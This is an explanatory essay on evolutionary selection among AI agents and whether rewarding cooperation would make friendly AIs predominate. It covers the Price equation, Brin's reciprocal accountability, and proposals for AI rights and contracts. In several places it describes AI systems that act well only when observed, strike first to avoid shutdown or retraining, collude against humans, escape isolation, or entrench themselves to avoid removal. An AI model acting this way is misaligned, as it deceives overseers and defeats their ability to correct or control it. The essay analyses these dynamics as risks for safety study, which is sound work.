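# Selection among advanced AI agents: whether rewarding cooperation would make friendly systems spread

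## What selection among AI agents means

In evolutionary theory, selection is a change in the make-up of a population because some inherited variants leave more copies, or last longer, than others. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but it does not depend on genes, and researchers now apply it to AI agents. These are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as writing code, sending messages or spending money, without a person directing each step.

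Suppose many advanced agents compete for computing power, money and permission to run. Some kinds will spread and others will dwindle. One hope is that people, who control these resources at least to begin with, could give them to cooperative systems and withhold them from hostile ones until friendly AIs predominate. This idea draws on evolution, so it should be checked against evolutionary theory on points that everyday talk of "survival of the fittest" leaves vague: what passes from one agent to the next, what counts as success, and whether the trait that people reward is the trait they want.

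### Variation, inheritance and differential copying

Most discussions start from a single page of *The Units of Selection*, where the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions. A population will evolve as long as it meets all three.

1. *Variation.* Individuals differ in form or behaviour.
2. *Differential copying.* Different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
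3. *Inheritance.* Offspring take after their parents.

Lewontin's original wording requires reproductive success itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, showed that this requirement is stronger than necessary. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, then average height will rise, even if height makes no difference to anyone's success in the next generation. It is enough for the trait to be heritable, and offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the parents' generation.

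Lewontin's conditions for selection don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so culture counts alongside genes. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. A process can also qualify when humans do the choosing. Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant, and George Price wanted one definition for both. Price's *The Nature of Selection*, written in about 1971 and published posthumously in 1995, counts even taking one book from a bookcase as selection, because that book passes into the next set and the others leave nothing. A random pick would not qualify, because a book's success would then be unrelated to any of its properties.

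### What an AI could pass on

At least four things could act as genes for AI agents. The most obvious is a model's *weights*, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A weight file is easy to copy exactly. But Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that reproduces by copying its own file introduces no new variation, so it replicates without evolving. If a population of exact copiers already contains different kinds of model, selection can still change how common each kind is, but only until one kind remains.

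A *system prompt* is the text that an operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Two agents with identical weights and different prompts can act quite differently, and when a prompt works well, other people copy it with small edits. An *agent template* is the surrounding program, which provides the tools, memory and division of labour that turn a model into an agent. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the changes that help.

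The fourth candidate is the *training recipe*, meaning the architecture, data and training environments from which developers build a model. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts the reuse of a successful recipe as inheritance even when the new model takes no weights from the old one. Hintze tested an extreme version of this with tiny language models, of about 1.2 million weights each, that write out a program. Running the program trains a new model, which then writes out the program again. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring programs were exact copies. The others contained errors, and every error was fatal. Hintze then added comments to the program, which the computer never executes. One model miscopied "ever" as "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error. So a recipe can carry heritable variation even when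 nobody copies the weights.

Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. A *replicator* makes copies of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an *interactor* as something that meets the environment as a whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. For AI agents, the candidate replicators are weights, prompts, templates and recipes, and the interactor is the running agent. A customer who drops a rude assistant is reacting to the running agent, but the prompt may be what becomes less common as a result, and the weights behind it may stay in use under a politer prompt.

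How far AI systems meet the three conditions is disputed. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that systems that meet them may soon emerge from current trends.

### Fitness and the arithmetic of shares

A variant's fitness is the average number of copies or successors it leaves per round, relative to its rivals. A round, or generation, is one cycle of copying, replacement or retraining. High fitness does not mean that a variant is good. A flattering, unreliable assistant is fitter than an excellent one if more people install it.

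The rule for updating shares is short. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

$$q_i' = q_i \, \frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

where $q_i$ is the share of variant $i$ before the round, $q_i'$ the share that descends from it afterwards, $w_i$ its fitness, and $\bar{w}$ the average fitness of the population. With two variants, A and B, dividing one equation by the other makes the average drop out:

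$$\frac{q_A'}{q_B'} = \frac{q_A}{q_B} \times \frac{w_A}{w_B}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of kind A against kind B by the ratio of their fitnesses. If a population starts with 20 agents of kind A and 80 of kind B, the odds are 0.25. If each A agent leaves 1.2 successors per round on average and each B agent leaves 1.0, the odds grow by a fifth each round.

| Rounds | Odds of A against B | Share of A |
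|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 10 | 1.55 | 61% |
| 20 | 9.58 | 91% |

Only the ratio of A's successors to B's affects their shares of the population. If A left 0.6 successors and B left 0.5, the shares would follow the same path while the whole population shrank, so people can select by deleting agents as well as by copying them. Larger ratios change the shares very quickly. Lewontin describes evening primroses in which one type of pollen out-fertilises another by 2.7 to 1. If nothing opposed it, that advantage would cut the weaker type tenfold in 2.3 generations.

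Initial rarity is the main thing that slows a variant's spread. At a ratio of 1.2, a variant that starts as one agent in a million needs about 76 rounds to match the rest in number. Lo and Zhao prove more generally, in their own model, that a population changing by selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour is rare at the start.

Selection also depends on how fast types reproduce. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both leave exactly two offspring per individual, one after a day and the other after two days. The fast type takes over because it doubles each day, while the slow one grows by a factor of about 1.4. Comparisons of AI agents should therefore count copies over the same period, since one developer may replace its agents weekly and another yearly.

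A variant's fitness also depends on its environment. Lewontin reports an experiment on RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Using rewards and penalties to steer AI populations would be like adding the chemical, because the advantage they create lasts only as long as they remain in place. An agent's environment also includes the other agents, so its fitness can depend on the current mix of the population. Lewontin thought this kind of selection might even be the rule, in which case the ratio in the table would change from round to round.

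### The Price equation

The update rule follows variants. Often the interesting quantity is an average: how cooperative is this population, and why did that change? For this, biologists use an equation that Price published in the early 1970s. In Frank's notation,

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w \, \Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is any measurable trait, $\bar{z}$ is its average, and $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in that average over one round. In words, the change in the average trait equals the covariance of trait and success, divided by mean fitness, plus transmission bias.

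The covariance is the *selection term*. It is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait has no linear association with success or when every agent has the same amount of it. The *transmission term* is the average difference between each agent and its own successors, weighted by the number of successors. It includes changes that selection does not cause, such as those from copying errors, retraining, or new circumstances. Frank stresses that it covers all such changes, even those caused by lightning strikes.

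The derivation takes one line and assumes nothing about biology. The change in the average is $\sum q_i' z_i' - \sum q_i z_i$. Adding and subtracting $\sum q_i' z_i$ splits it into $\sum (\Delta q_i) z_i$, the change due to shares with traits held fixed, and $\sum q_i' (\Delta z_i)$, the change due to traits at the new shares.

For that reason, some theorists regard the equation as empty, like a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts the comparison but replies that this is the most important thing for someone learning the game to know. The equation predicts nothing by itself, but Gardner lists four things that anyone making a prediction has to specify: the unit that selection acts on, the population in which units compete, the trait, and the measure of success. The claim that "selection will favour friendly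 AIs" leaves most of these unspecified.

### One company and ten assistants

In a hypothetical example, a company tries out ten customer-service assistants and scores each on how quickly it closes cases. Five of them stop to warn customers about billing errors the customers had missed, even though this lowers their own scores. These five are *cooperative*, meaning that they act to benefit another party at some disadvantage to themselves. The managers read the transcripts, like the warnings, discard the other five assistants and run two copies of each one they keep.

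The unit is the assistant, the population is the ten assistants, the trait is whether an assistant warns customers (1 if it does, 0 if not), and success is the number of copies made of it (2 or 0, with a mean of 1). The trait's average rises from 0.5 to 1, and the covariance between the trait and success is 0.5, so selection accounts for the whole increase. If the company then fine-tunes its ten copies on records of quickly closed cases, and this causes one of them to stop warning customers, the transmission term is −0.1 and the net gain is 0.4.

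The example so far concerns behaviour, whereas *friendly* describes motives. A friendly agent is disposed to respect human interests even when it is unobserved and gains nothing by doing so. A *hostile* agent is disposed to act against those interests when it would benefit, however it behaves under observation. Suppose that three of the original ten agents are friendly and that the company kept all three. The other two it kept are hostile and warn customers only because managers read the transcripts. The five rejected agents are also hostile. The friendly share then rises from 30% to 60%. The managers didn't select for friendliness, but it became more common because it tended to accompany behaviour they could see. Price compares this to a prospector who chooses ore for its visible gold and so also collects silver, which is hard to recognise, to the extent that the two metals occur together.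 Traits that occur together in this way are called *correlated traits*.

If we leave the fine-tuning aside, all ten assistants warn customers in the next review. The managers then have no difference in conduct to select on, so the covariance is zero and the friendly share stays at 60% however often they repeat the review. Hendrycks, who argues for a much gloomier outcome, also separates conduct from motive, but in defining selfishness. He calls an AI "selfish" if it behaves in ways that help it spread, whether or not it intends to.

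In a second version of the story, the company keeps all ten assistants and announces a *sanction*, a loss for detected bad conduct. Any assistant that fails to report a billing error will get less computing time. The five silent assistants start reporting. Customers are as well off as in the first version, but no selection has taken place, because the same ten assistants remain in the same numbers. This is an *incentive effect*, a change in how existing agents behave. In the Price equation it appears entirely in the transmission term, with each assistant counting as its own successor. If the company drops the sanction, the five may well stop reporting again, whereas dropping a selection policy does not bring back the assistants it removed.

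Real policies tend to change both how existing agents behave and which agents are in the population. A firm that switches from hourly wages to pay per piece gets more work out of its current staff, and it also attracts and keeps faster workers. Someone who sees only the total output can't tell how much each effect contributed. The same is true when a population of AIs becomes better behaved after people start to reward good behaviour. Competition alone is also little proof of selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that competitive pressure can exist where adaptation is impossible.

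People also use the word "selection" for training, which adds to the confusion. Developers train a model mainly by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whichever direction reduces a measured error. Hammond and colleagues compare this to the development of a single organism. Developers, customers and regulators later choose which models to use, copy or ban, and Hammond and colleagues compare those choices to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. The suppliers had already trained the ten assistants, so the company's choice among them is selection of this later kind.

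The boundary is less clear when agents learn on the job and their successors keep what they learned. Lo and Zhao separate three cases. Under Darwinian evolution, each lineage's behaviour is fixed and only the lineages' shares of the population change. Under Lamarckian evolution, agents learn and pass on the improvement. Under what they call agent-directed evolution, agents also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, the agent-directed process adapts fastest in their model and the Darwinian process slowest. If that carries over to real systems, the transmission term could easily be much larger than the selection term, because a retraining run can change every agent in a population at once, in a direction unrelated to which agents people had been rewarding. But Lo and Zhao also show that when the test favours the wrong behaviour, extra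 search only brings agents to that behaviour sooner.

### Why many agents and not one

Selection requires a population of agents. If a single AI came to dominate everything else, there would be no rivals to favour over it, so rewarding cooperation could not influence which systems spread.

The reasons to expect many AI agents are partly economic. Hammond and colleagues observe that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of running instances. Hendrycks adds that many AIs can work in parallel, and that armies, companies and private users want different things from them. He also thinks increasingly competent systems are more likely to spread gradually than one system is to jump from incompetent to competent at everything. Running large numbers of agents is already routine. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes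 problem in September 2026, which ran roughly 10,000 agents at once.

Ten thousand instances of one model with the same prompt are all one variant, however, so selection cannot act among them. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many of the world's agents. If so, much of the variation would be in prompts and templates. People who reward good agents would mostly be choosing among those, and the models' weights would barely change.

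The whole argument depends on many AI agents existing at once, which is not certain. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first power-seeking general AI tries to disable all later ones. It ends up alone if it can prepare an attack before the second AI has arrived and prepared a defence. In their model, a lone winner is almost certain if the average lag between the first and second AI is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the average lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30 days to prepare, with the defence time unchanged, the probability of a lone winner is about 0.3%. They make a provisional case that attacks will be quick relative to both lag and defence, which would favour a single winner.

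Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would still prefer a world of many AIs, provided that the AIs do not fight constantly. They suppose that each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. A single winner would then have the same chance of being on humanity's side, while about 10% of a large population would be. Their thought experiment keeps that share fixed, but selection could change it. If a friendly AI left, on average, 1.2 successors for every one left by another AI, the friendly share would grow from a tenth to half of the population in about twelve rounds. If friendly AIs left fewer successors than the rest, their share would shrink towards nothing.

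## The proposal to give resources to cooperative AIs

Proposals for rewarding cooperative AIs have come from science fiction, law and early research on AI risk. Some rely on incentives, some on selection, and some on both.

### Brin's reciprocal accountability

The physicist and science fiction writer David Brin made one such proposal in *Give Every AI a Soul*, published in WIRED in 2023. He claims that powerful people have only ever been restrained by powerful rivals with a reason to catch them out. For example, lawyers oppose each other in court, companies compete in markets, and experts challenge other experts. Brin calls this *reciprocal accountability*. He thinks it would suit AIs because they will soon act too quickly for human regulators to follow, while other AIs could keep up.

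People would therefore reward AIs for detecting and reporting each other's misconduct. Brin suggests giving them memory, processing power or access to physical resources whenever a report stops something bad. Nobody would have to define every offence in advance, and the system might keep working as AIs improved, because the AIs reporting misconduct would improve too. Brin had discussed reciprocal accountability and incentives for AIs earlier that year, in a podcast interview for the engineering company Jacobs (2023).

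The plan needs AIs to compete with each other, so Brin wants people to encourage them to form separate individuals of roughly equal strength. He rejects three common pictures of the future. In one, a few companies and governments run all the AIs, which he likens to feudalism. In another, AIs copy themselves into every computer they can reach, which he calls chaos. In the last, a single system absorbs the rest and rules as a despot.

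The payments for reporting give an AI that wants more memory an incentive to expose fraud, whatever else it wants. Brin adds a form of selection in a July 2023 blog post, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, which proposes that people also reward AIs that grow more capable and act benevolently "by letting them reproduce". These AIs would divide into smaller entities, so that none outgrew its competitors. He calls this step tricky and expects some AIs to cheat, perhaps by flooding the world with offspring.

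Brin published *AIlien Minds* in March 2026 and regularly posts additions to it. In the May 2026 updates, he argues that people can guide AIs only by changing "the reward structures of cyber-evolution". He also warns that selection can work against human control. After a cloud company began to offer Google's Gemini model on a server cut off from all networks, Brin objected that isolating AIs favours any that escape, and that the escapees will be the ancestors of all later AIs.

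Brin relies on both incentives and selection, but the two may reward different traits. Rewarding AIs for reports favours those that are good at detection, whether or not they are benevolent. A hostile AI could expose its rivals simply to get their share of the computing power. Only the permission to reproduce depends on benevolence, and Brin does not explain in either post how to measure it.

### Why identity comes first

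Brin's first requirement is that each AI have a lasting identity. An agent that can shed its record is very hard to reward or punish. Suppose a trading agent cheats a customer, a rival exposes it, and the marketplace bans it. If a new account costs ten dollars, the agent loses only ten dollars and whatever goodwill its old name had earned. Raising the fine on the old account makes no difference, because the agent can abandon that account. Rewards have a similar problem, since a good reputation is worth little if other agents can borrow the name it belongs to.

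An AI is harder to identify than a person, because one program can run as a thousand copies or change its function within seconds. Brin cites the identity consultant Guy Huntington, who gives the example of a medical AI that needs access to patients' data and must leave a trail that others can check. Huntington proposes that a major institution run a register of AIs. Brin doubts that a register is enough, because a capable AI might forge any identifying code, even one on a blockchain (a shared ledger meant to be tamper-proof).

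He proposes that every AI above a certain level of ability keep an identifying core, which he calls a *Soul Kernel*, in one particular piece of physical memory, though the AI could do most of its work elsewhere. Customers and rival AIs could query the kernel to confirm whom they were dealing with, much as a shopkeeper checks a driving licence. Less capable AIs would need a more capable one to vouch for them.

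People, institutions and friendly AIs would enforce this by refusing to do business with any AI that did not verify itself. Brin expects such refusals to spread faster than legislation, and they would not require every government to agree. AIs would also have less reason to drop a name with a bad reputation, because an AI with no name could hardly trade. An AI that lost its kernel, for example through a court judgment, would become an outlaw unless it found another trusted host or offered a revised version of itself that seemed better.

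A physical kernel is only as secure as the computer that holds it. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann also favour decentralised systems that watch one another, but they point out that any rules AIs enforce on each other depend on the security of the underlying software. In their view, engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but a multi-trillion-dollar industry already runs on insecure foundations, and few firms want to rebuild from scratch. This problem with enforcing rules applies whether or not selection is taking place.

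Giving AIs separate identities doesn't guarantee that their interests will differ. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brin expects that AIs will easily split into independent units but may find it difficult to keep those units sincerely competing. If two AIs share the same weights and goals, giving each its own kernel does not make them rivals.

While incentives have to track individual agents, selection also requires a record of each agent's lineage, meaning the weights, prompt, template and training recipe it came from. Brin's kernel would not supply that record by itself. If a regulator deletes one agent for fraud while 9,999 other registered agents run on the same weights and prompt, it has punished the culprit but removed only one in ten thousand copies of the fraud-prone variant.

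### Property and contracts for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from the danger of a fight between humans and AIs. They propose giving capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. The proposal is meant to protect humans, so the argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

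The AIs in question can plan strategically and have goals that conflict with human goals. They are also moderately powerful, meaning that humans can't reliably control them but that fighting humans would still be risky for them. Under present law, such an AI is its developer's property. If the developer finds that the AI's goals differ from its own, it has good reason to shut the AI down or retrain it. An AI that foresees this has good reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They treat all humans as one player and all AIs as the other, with illustrative payoffs:

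| | Humans attack | Humans do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs do not attack** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down and so have nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted is little better. In the model, such a right could leave AIs with 1,500 if they obey humans who exploit them, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans would get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But this depends heavily on the numbers. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the total would be too small to give the AIs more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. The AIs would also have to trust humans not to withdraw the right later, and humans would have a motive to withdraw it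 because it reduces their payoff.

Contracts are more promising because both parties gain from them. A court could enforce a small trade, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for some computing time. A contract not to fight would be worthless, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. In the model, each small trade brings each side only 3 units, but trading can continue indefinitely unless one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have taken in a surprise attack.

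This calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades would suffice. If each trade is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, the total can never exceed $3/(1-\delta)$. That ceiling is above 5,000 only if $\delta$ is greater than 0.9994, meaning each trade loses less than 0.06% of the previous one's value. Parties that trade daily can therefore discount the future by up to about 20% a year, but parties that trade once a year must discount it by less than 0.06% a year. An impatient AI, or one that expects humans to change the law soon, might still prefer to attack.

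Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side still does best to attack if it expects the other to do so. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate. As evidence that trade promotes peace, they cite an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks. Those people became more likely to vote for peace. The result supports the general idea, but an AI's position could be very different from that of humans who shared a region and stood to suffer from a war.

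Property also makes sanctions effective, because an AI that owns something has something to lose. Courts could fine it or exclude it from certain markets. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as not buying weapons or political influence and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. Without these limits, an AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that humans could no longer deter it. They also argue that trade with humans could remain profitable long after AIs surpass people at every task.

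Salib and Goldstein's case rests entirely on incentives. They would deny AIs the right to reproduce, because software is so easy to copy that AIs could soon outnumber people and coordinate against them. They also suggest that many copies with identical goals may amount to a single decision-maker, in which case there would be no population to select from. They do not expect AIs to become friendly, but want them to have reasons to behave well, just as a company can have reasons to honour its contracts without caring about its customers.

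In their proposal, selection also conflicts with incentives. To select against hostile AIs, people have to delete them or let their share of the population shrink. But an AI that expects this has the motive for attack that contracts are supposed to remove. People could avoid deletion by making extra copies of the AIs they prefer, but that may not reassure the others if the copies take over most of the computers. Anyone who combines selection with incentives would have to offer the losing AIs enough to make defeat tolerable.

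### Older proposals based on law and evolution

Many of these ideas are older than today's AI agents. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. Some of these proposals rely on law and trade. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people should care less about what AIs want and more about whether they respect property. By analogy, younger people could band together and take retirees' wealth, but they generally let retirees keep it. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall likewise wants dealings between humans and machines to follow universal rules of property and reciprocity. The roboticist Hans Moravec would add taxes to support humans and laws requiring AIs to have safe and subservient programming.

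Hanson's proposal works through incentives, as does this form of Hall's. Moravec's programming requirement dictates how developers build AIs, so it is neither an incentive nor selection. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that an AI could respect property and still do great harm, for example by talking people into a series of bad bargains until they had almost nothing left. They also think some AIs may never adopt cooperative values, whatever their environment, so legal schemes need strong enforcement. As AIs grow more powerful, humans could not provide that enforcement alone. They would need AIs that reliably shared human values, and being able to build those would already solve much of the problem.

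Brin's proposal partly avoids this difficulty, because it relies on rivalry between the watchers and does not require them to be friendly. But someone still has to decide which accusations are true and hand out the rewards. If humans can't follow the evidence, they will have to trust some AI's account of it.

Another group of proposals relies on evolution. Hall expects self-improving AIs to compete with one another, which would eliminate traits that put an AI at a serious disadvantage. He looks for *evolutionary invariants*, traits that would survive this competition and also lead AIs to treat humans well. His candidates are self-interest, long planning horizons, knowledge, an understanding of evolutionary ethics, and guaranteed honesty. He includes self-interest because an AI that doesn't care what happens to it is difficult to punish. Hall therefore relies on both selection and incentives,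 since he expects selection to preserve the self-interest that makes incentives work.

Other writers whom Sotala and Yampolskiy group with Hall make different claims. András Kornai suggests that respect for others' freedom and well-being may follow logically from being a rational agent. If so, AIs with that respect would outcompete AIs without it, which is a claim about selection. Mark Waser argues that sufficiently intelligent minds will become cooperative for game-theoretic reasons. On that view, an AI could change its conduct by reasoning about its situation, without any change in which AIs exist. James Gips and Laszlo Versenyi hope for robots wise enough to see that their own well-being depends on cooperating with humans, which is an appeal to incentives.

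In all these cases, competition or good reasoning is supposed to produce decent AIs without anyone selecting them. Sotala and Yampolskiy also mention a proposal for developers to select AIs themselves, by breeding them over many generations and keeping those that were both the most intelligent and the most moral. However, an AI that behaves well in the developers' tests may behave very differently elsewhere.

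Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that open competition would help humans. They suggest it may favour the AIs least burdened by goals such as respecting human values, because pursuing those goals takes resources. They also think the most successful strategy is to appear cooperative and cheat when nobody will find out.

### The selection argument, premise by premise

The hope that rewards will make friendly AIs predominate combines Brin's idea of permission to reproduce with the deliberate selection that breeders practice. The argument can be stated as six premises and a conclusion.

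1. AIs differ from one another, their successors inherit some of the differences, and some kinds leave more successors than others.
2. People, or institutions that answer to them, control what copying depends on.
3. Rewards for cooperation and sanctions for hostility outweigh whatever AIs gain by being hostile.
4. The cooperation that people reward includes cooperation with humans.
5. Those who judge the AIs can tell friendly agents from hostile ones.
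6. Human control of the resources lasts.

Therefore, friendly AIs will come to predominate and will continue to do so.

Choosing among AIs would have no lasting effect if they did not differ, or if their successors did not inherit the differences. Suppose a developer builds each model afresh, and one model's conduct is no guide to the next model's. Customers could abandon every hostile model and still face the same proportion of hostile models the following year. Incentives could still work, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal would be largely unaffected.

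If people did not control the resources needed to copy AIs, their rewards would be only one of many influences on which AIs spread. An AI that could steal computing power, or persuade its users to keep it running, might spread without anyone's approval, and selection would favour AIs that steal and persuade. It also matters which people are in control, because a company that owns the servers may copy whichever agent earns the most.

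The rewards and sanctions must also be large enough to reverse any advantage hostile agents have in leaving successors. Smaller ones would only slow the decline of friendly agents. Suppose that hostile agents, after paying all their fines, still leave 1.1 successors for every one that a friendly agent leaves. If friendly agents began as half the population, their share would fall to about 28% in ten rounds.

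The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but AIs could become very cooperative with each other at humans' expense. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that a group of similarly powerful AIs might work together to exploit people. Under Brin's scheme, the AIs might agree never to report one another, and the most trustworthy AIs would be best at keeping that agreement.

Hostile agents that behaved well under observation, like the two assistants the company kept, would spread as fast as friendly ones if the judges could not tell them apart. People would still benefit from the good conduct while it lasted, which is enough for some purposes. A court enforcing a contract, for example, needs to know whether the AI delivered the vaccine design, and the AI's motives are irrelevant.

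The main advantage of selection over incentives alone is that agents that were already friendly would have no reason to change if human control ended, whereas incentives would stop working immediately. But unless the friendly majority took over rewarding and punishing, friendly agents could still lose ground to hostile ones once the rewards stopped. For example, if 99% of AIs were friendly at that point, and each hostile agent then left 1.2 successors for every one left by a friendly agent, hostile agents would make up half the population after about 25 rounds.

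## Who controls the copying of AIs

The selection argument assumes that AIs vary, inherit traits and spread unequally, and that people control what determines which AIs get copied. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued over both assumptions since 2023. Most accept that AI systems can evolve, but they disagree about whether people still choose which AIs spread, as a farmer chooses which cows to breed, or whether competition is starting to determine this instead.

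### Competition between firms and armies

Hendrycks, who opened the dispute, thinks natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because competition will weaken whatever safety measures people adopt. He also thinks natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AIs would probably be selfish, even if some developers managed to build altruistic ones.

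He tells a story to show how this could happen. Companies give agents goals such as "plan a new marketing campaign", along with constraints. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a careless one tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The careless company's agent has every option the other agent has, plus some illegal ones. Suppose that breaking the law makes no difference in 95 tasks out of 100, but doubles the profit in the other five and goes unnoticed. If each task done legally earns one unit, the careful agent earns 100 units and the careless one 105. If companies then copy agents in proportion to their earnings, careless agents will grow from half of the population to 90% in about 45 rounds.

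In the same story, companies stop checking an agent's work after it has gone months without a mistake, because checking looks like a waste of money. They give agents vaguer tasks and let them use bank accounts, control other AIs, and hire and fire people. Companies that refuse lose business to competitors. Hendrycks expects rivalry between states to have a similar effect on governments and armies.

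Some traits that help an AI spread have little to do with how well it works. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and one so built into daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. The owner is more likely to get rid of the first, so the second lasts longer. An AI could also spread by seeming more useful than it is, or by gaining influence over the people who decide whether to keep it.

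Hendrycks compares three generations of systems as evidence that competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. At each step, developers gave up some understanding in return for better performance.

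This history supports the first step of the argument better than the second. It shows that people will accept systems they understand less if those systems do more. But a system can be hard to understand without being selfish, and developers adopted deep learning because it served their purposes.

The story of the careless agent casts more doubt on the second premise. Managers make every decision in it, so people formally control the copying, but competitive pressure may keep a manager from choosing a law-abiding agent even if they would prefer one. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent such competition. He doubts that reciprocity or kinship, which sustain much of the cooperation among animals, would protect humans from advanced AIs.

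### Darwinian spaces and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that AIs can meet Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions also cover a breeder choosing puppies, but the examples of ruthless behaviour come from wild animals, which nobody selects.

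They separate the two using a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Each evolving population has a position in a *Darwinian space*, whose dimensions include how faithfully its members copy themselves, how much their success depends on their own characteristics rather than luck, and how smooth the *fitness landscape* is. On a smooth landscape, a small change in design makes a small difference to success, so a population can improve gradually, while on a rugged one a small change may ruin a good design.

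Some populations are *paradigm* cases, which evolve in the way Darwin described for plants and animals. Others are marginal. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves and spread at different rates, but no new variants arise. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are far from the paradigm in several respects.

| Dimension | Paradigm cases | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation, sex and other reshuffling of genes | Copying errors, or changes that designers make on purpose |
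| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | Also from rivals and from much older systems |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Direction of selection | Nobody plans it | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Inheritance from rivals is called *horizontal transmission*. When one company adopts another's technique, their lines of descent mix, and Boudry and Friederich argue that this somewhat weakens natural selection. Bacteria give us reason to doubt that it makes evolution safer. They become resistant to antibiotics partly by taking up genes from different lineages, which is faster than waiting for the right mutation. Rob Brooks explains in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* how something similar could happen with AIs. A language model might predict what it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that provides it. Horizontal transmission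 also makes it harder for people to delete a bad variant, since its most useful parts may already be in other systems.

Boudry and Friederich consider the last dimension in the table the most important. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people control an organism's reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated population still undergoes selection, but success depends on what the breeders want. People have bred many dog breeds to be meek and obedient, and have killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. In these breeds, selfishness towards humans reduces fitness.

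If AIs are domesticated in this sense, developers and customers can breed them for docility too. A company that finds that its model is deceptive will try to remove the deception from the next version. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with even a slight edge in serving people to "multiply and take over the gene pool".

A domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill while keeping full control of their reproduction. So the analogy with domestication only shows that selection *can* favour friendliness when people control it. The second premise of the selection argument must also assume that the people who control copying want AIs that respect human interests in general, and that they are able to act on that wish.

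Boudry and Friederich answer the point about affordability with examples from older technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators require it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, though some early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

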